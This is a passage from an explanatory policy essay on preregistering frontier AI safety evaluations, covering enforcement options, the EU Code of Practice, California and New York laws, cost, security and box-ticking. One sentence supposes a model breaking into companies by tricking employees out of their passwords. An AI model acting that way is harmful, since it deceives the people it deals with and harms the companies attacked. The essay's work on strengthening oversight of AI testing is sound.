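Journal editors can't force AI developers to register evaluations as they forced drug companies to register trials, and voluntary efforts in AI research have stayed small. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but according to *Reproducibility*, such initiatives drew few submissions compared with the main conferences.

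Regulators are the most obvious substitute. McKernon and colleagues propose letting them fine a developer a percentage of its annual turnover for failing to register a model. Such a fine would grow with the company, unlike the FDA's fixed daily fine. But the FDA has hardly ever fined anyone, and a regulator facing a few very large AI companies might be just as reluctant.

A regulator could instead refuse to accept an unregistered test as evidence that a model is below a threshold, much as journal editors refused to publish unregistered trials. The developer would then have to apply the safeguards for the higher level, whatever the test showed. Like the editors, an official would only have to check an entry number and a date, without proving that anyone had cheated. This works only where the law already makes safeguards depend on a risk assessment.

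Outside evaluators could agree to test models only under a registered plan. Few teams are qualified, so they would have some influence if they acted together, as the journal editors did. However, they depend on developers for access and sometimes for payment, and a developer could turn to a less demanding team or run the evaluation itself.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows how much control developers had over outside testing. Google DeepMind paid its external testers for their time, and its own staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the internal reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers, so nobody else could ask them for their plans.

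Large customers could refuse to buy a model without a registered evaluation. McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on a legal version of this idea, which would require companies that use frontier models to check that the models are registered. Government departments and banks could require registered evaluations in their contracts without waiting for a law. Carro and colleagues note that PREP-Eval could serve as a set of requirements in an evaluation contract.

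Customers mostly want to know whether a model works and whether it is safe for them. A bank has little reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, unless the law or its insurer gives it one. Customers also have no influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, where a model that automates AI research might do the most harm. A mandatory register therefore probably needs regulators, though customers and evaluators can make it harder to evade.

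### What current rules demand

The EU comes closest to requiring a register. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to set measurable tiers for each main type of risk, based on what a model can do. Signatories must also match the skill of likely attackers when they elicit a model's abilities. The glossary lists sufficiently large samples and measured statistical power among the signs of a sound test.

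A signatory must normally give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, a report on a model by the time it goes on the market. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risk, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering answers from a test, but they don't reveal tests the company left out because it considered them irrelevant.

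The Code doesn't require a company to submit a test plan. The closest equivalent is the safety framework, which contains the risk tiers and which the company must confirm at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The tests may be over by then. If the company changed a tier after seeing the results, it would have to record how, why and when, and give the AI Office the new version of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could therefore detect a changed tier, but not a prompt or budget chosen after the company saw the results.

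The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. A review could add a duty to file evaluation plans.

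California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but not a separate plan for each test. It also protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*), which could support a register, since employees would be the people most likely to know about a run missing from the log.

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, both on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI systems, but the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary, so it can't force a developer to commit to an evaluation plan in advance. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry doesn't list the tests auditors run, but California could use it to support a register of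 evaluations by requiring auditors to file a plan before each test to stay on the list.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety protocols and reports of serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in one respect in September 2026, when they pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could greatly help a register by watching the log and noticing unrecorded runs. But the pledges don't oblige the companies to decide on their tests beforehand.

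| Rule or pledge | What it mainly requires | Must a developer fix a test plan before the test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, rigorous tests and a report to the AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework | No |
| California's SB 813 | Nothing of developers that don't take part | No |
| California's AB 1405 | Standards for AI auditors | No, since it registers auditors |
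| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols and incident reports | No |
| 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators | Access for outside evaluators | No |

### Time and cost

Developers release models every few months, and those competing with rivals will resent any new step before a launch. The sample entry takes six weeks from plan to results, but a careful developer would spend most of that time anyway. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and the sample entry allows about that long between the start of its invented run and the deadline. The developer could write the plan while the model was still training, since the entry fixes rules for choosing prompts and budgets rather than the final settings.

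Frequent updates are a more serious problem. A developer may change a model many times after release and couldn't repeat a six-week test for every change. The Code excuses a model from some duties if it is similar to a fully assessed model and scores no higher on quick benchmarks, within a small margin. A register could adopt the same exception, but the quick benchmarks would then need a registered plan too. Otherwise, a developer could use a favorable result on them to avoid the full assessment.

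The cost is modest by the standards of frontier AI. At $50 per attempt, five attempts at each of 400 tasks cost $100,000, and testing the previous model costs the same. If the budget rule doubled the price of an attempt twice, the total for both models would reach $800,000. *Reproducibility* points out that most AI research, unlike medicine or psychology, doesn't have to recruit volunteers, so large samples are easier to obtain, though not for uplift studies.

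Paskov and colleagues worry that if new standards create too much extra work for evaluators, they could keep new teams out of a field that is already short of skilled people. A register could avoid most of this extra work by requiring registration only for the tests that developers use to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Academics and outside groups could register their studies voluntarily.

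### Security

An institute that held every frontier developer's sealed plans would be an attractive target for spies, but it wouldn't need to keep everything in one place. Paskov and colleagues suggest secure research rooms on a developer's premises as a way to give outsiders close access to a model without leaks. Institute staff could read the most sensitive parts of a plan in such a room and take away only the hash, which they could later use to check whether anyone had changed the document.

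The final tasks are harder to protect in this way because the developer must not see them before the test. The institute would have to store them itself and replace them after each test, which for hacking means finding hundreds of new security flaws a year. The tasks could still leak. For the most dangerous biological tests, governments may reasonably decide to leave even the existence of certain tasks out of the public entry.

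### Immature methods

AI testing changes quickly, so a rule that fits this year's models may fit next year's poorly. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back progress in evaluation and do more harm than good. They propose that an expert body revise the standards regularly, perhaps every 12 months.

This objection does not apply to much of a register, because a register controls when a developer makes its choices and leaves the choices open. A developer could still explore a model freely, as the Code requires, and file dated amendments to its plan. The objection applies more strongly to the minimum elicitation field, which does set a standard. A minimum of three harnesses and ten prompts might seem generous when it is set but negligently low a year later.

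Barnett and Thiergart also point out that failure on a test task is reassuring only if a model would have to succeed at that task before it could do the dangerous thing. A model that can't exploit the 400 flaws might still break into companies by tricking employees out of their passwords. They want developers to justify such assumptions and their elicitation methods, and a register could include a field for these justifications. They add that the tests may be worth running even without a good justification. Weak methods therefore justify drawing weaker conclusions from a registered test, but they don't justify choosing the method after seeing the results.

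### Box-ticking

A developer could fill in every field with something vague or undemanding, then cite the entry number as a sign of responsibility. Paskov and colleagues raise a similar concern that standards in general could create a false sense that someone is managing the risks. There are grounds for this concern in medicine, where many trial entries don't even name a clear primary outcome.

An AI register would be much smaller than ClinicalTrials.gov, which holds far more trials than its staff could compare with published articles. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its obligations. Even if each company registered 20 tests a year, the register would receive at most 300 plans annually. Checking an AI test with long logs might take several days, much longer than COMPare needed for a drug trial, but a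 few dozen specialists could read every plan before the test and compare it with the report afterward.

Governments would have to hire specialists to read the entries, and AI companies can usually pay them more. In 2025, experts urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. If nobody reads the entries, a mandatory register could be worse than none, because an official number makes a weak test look more trustworthy.
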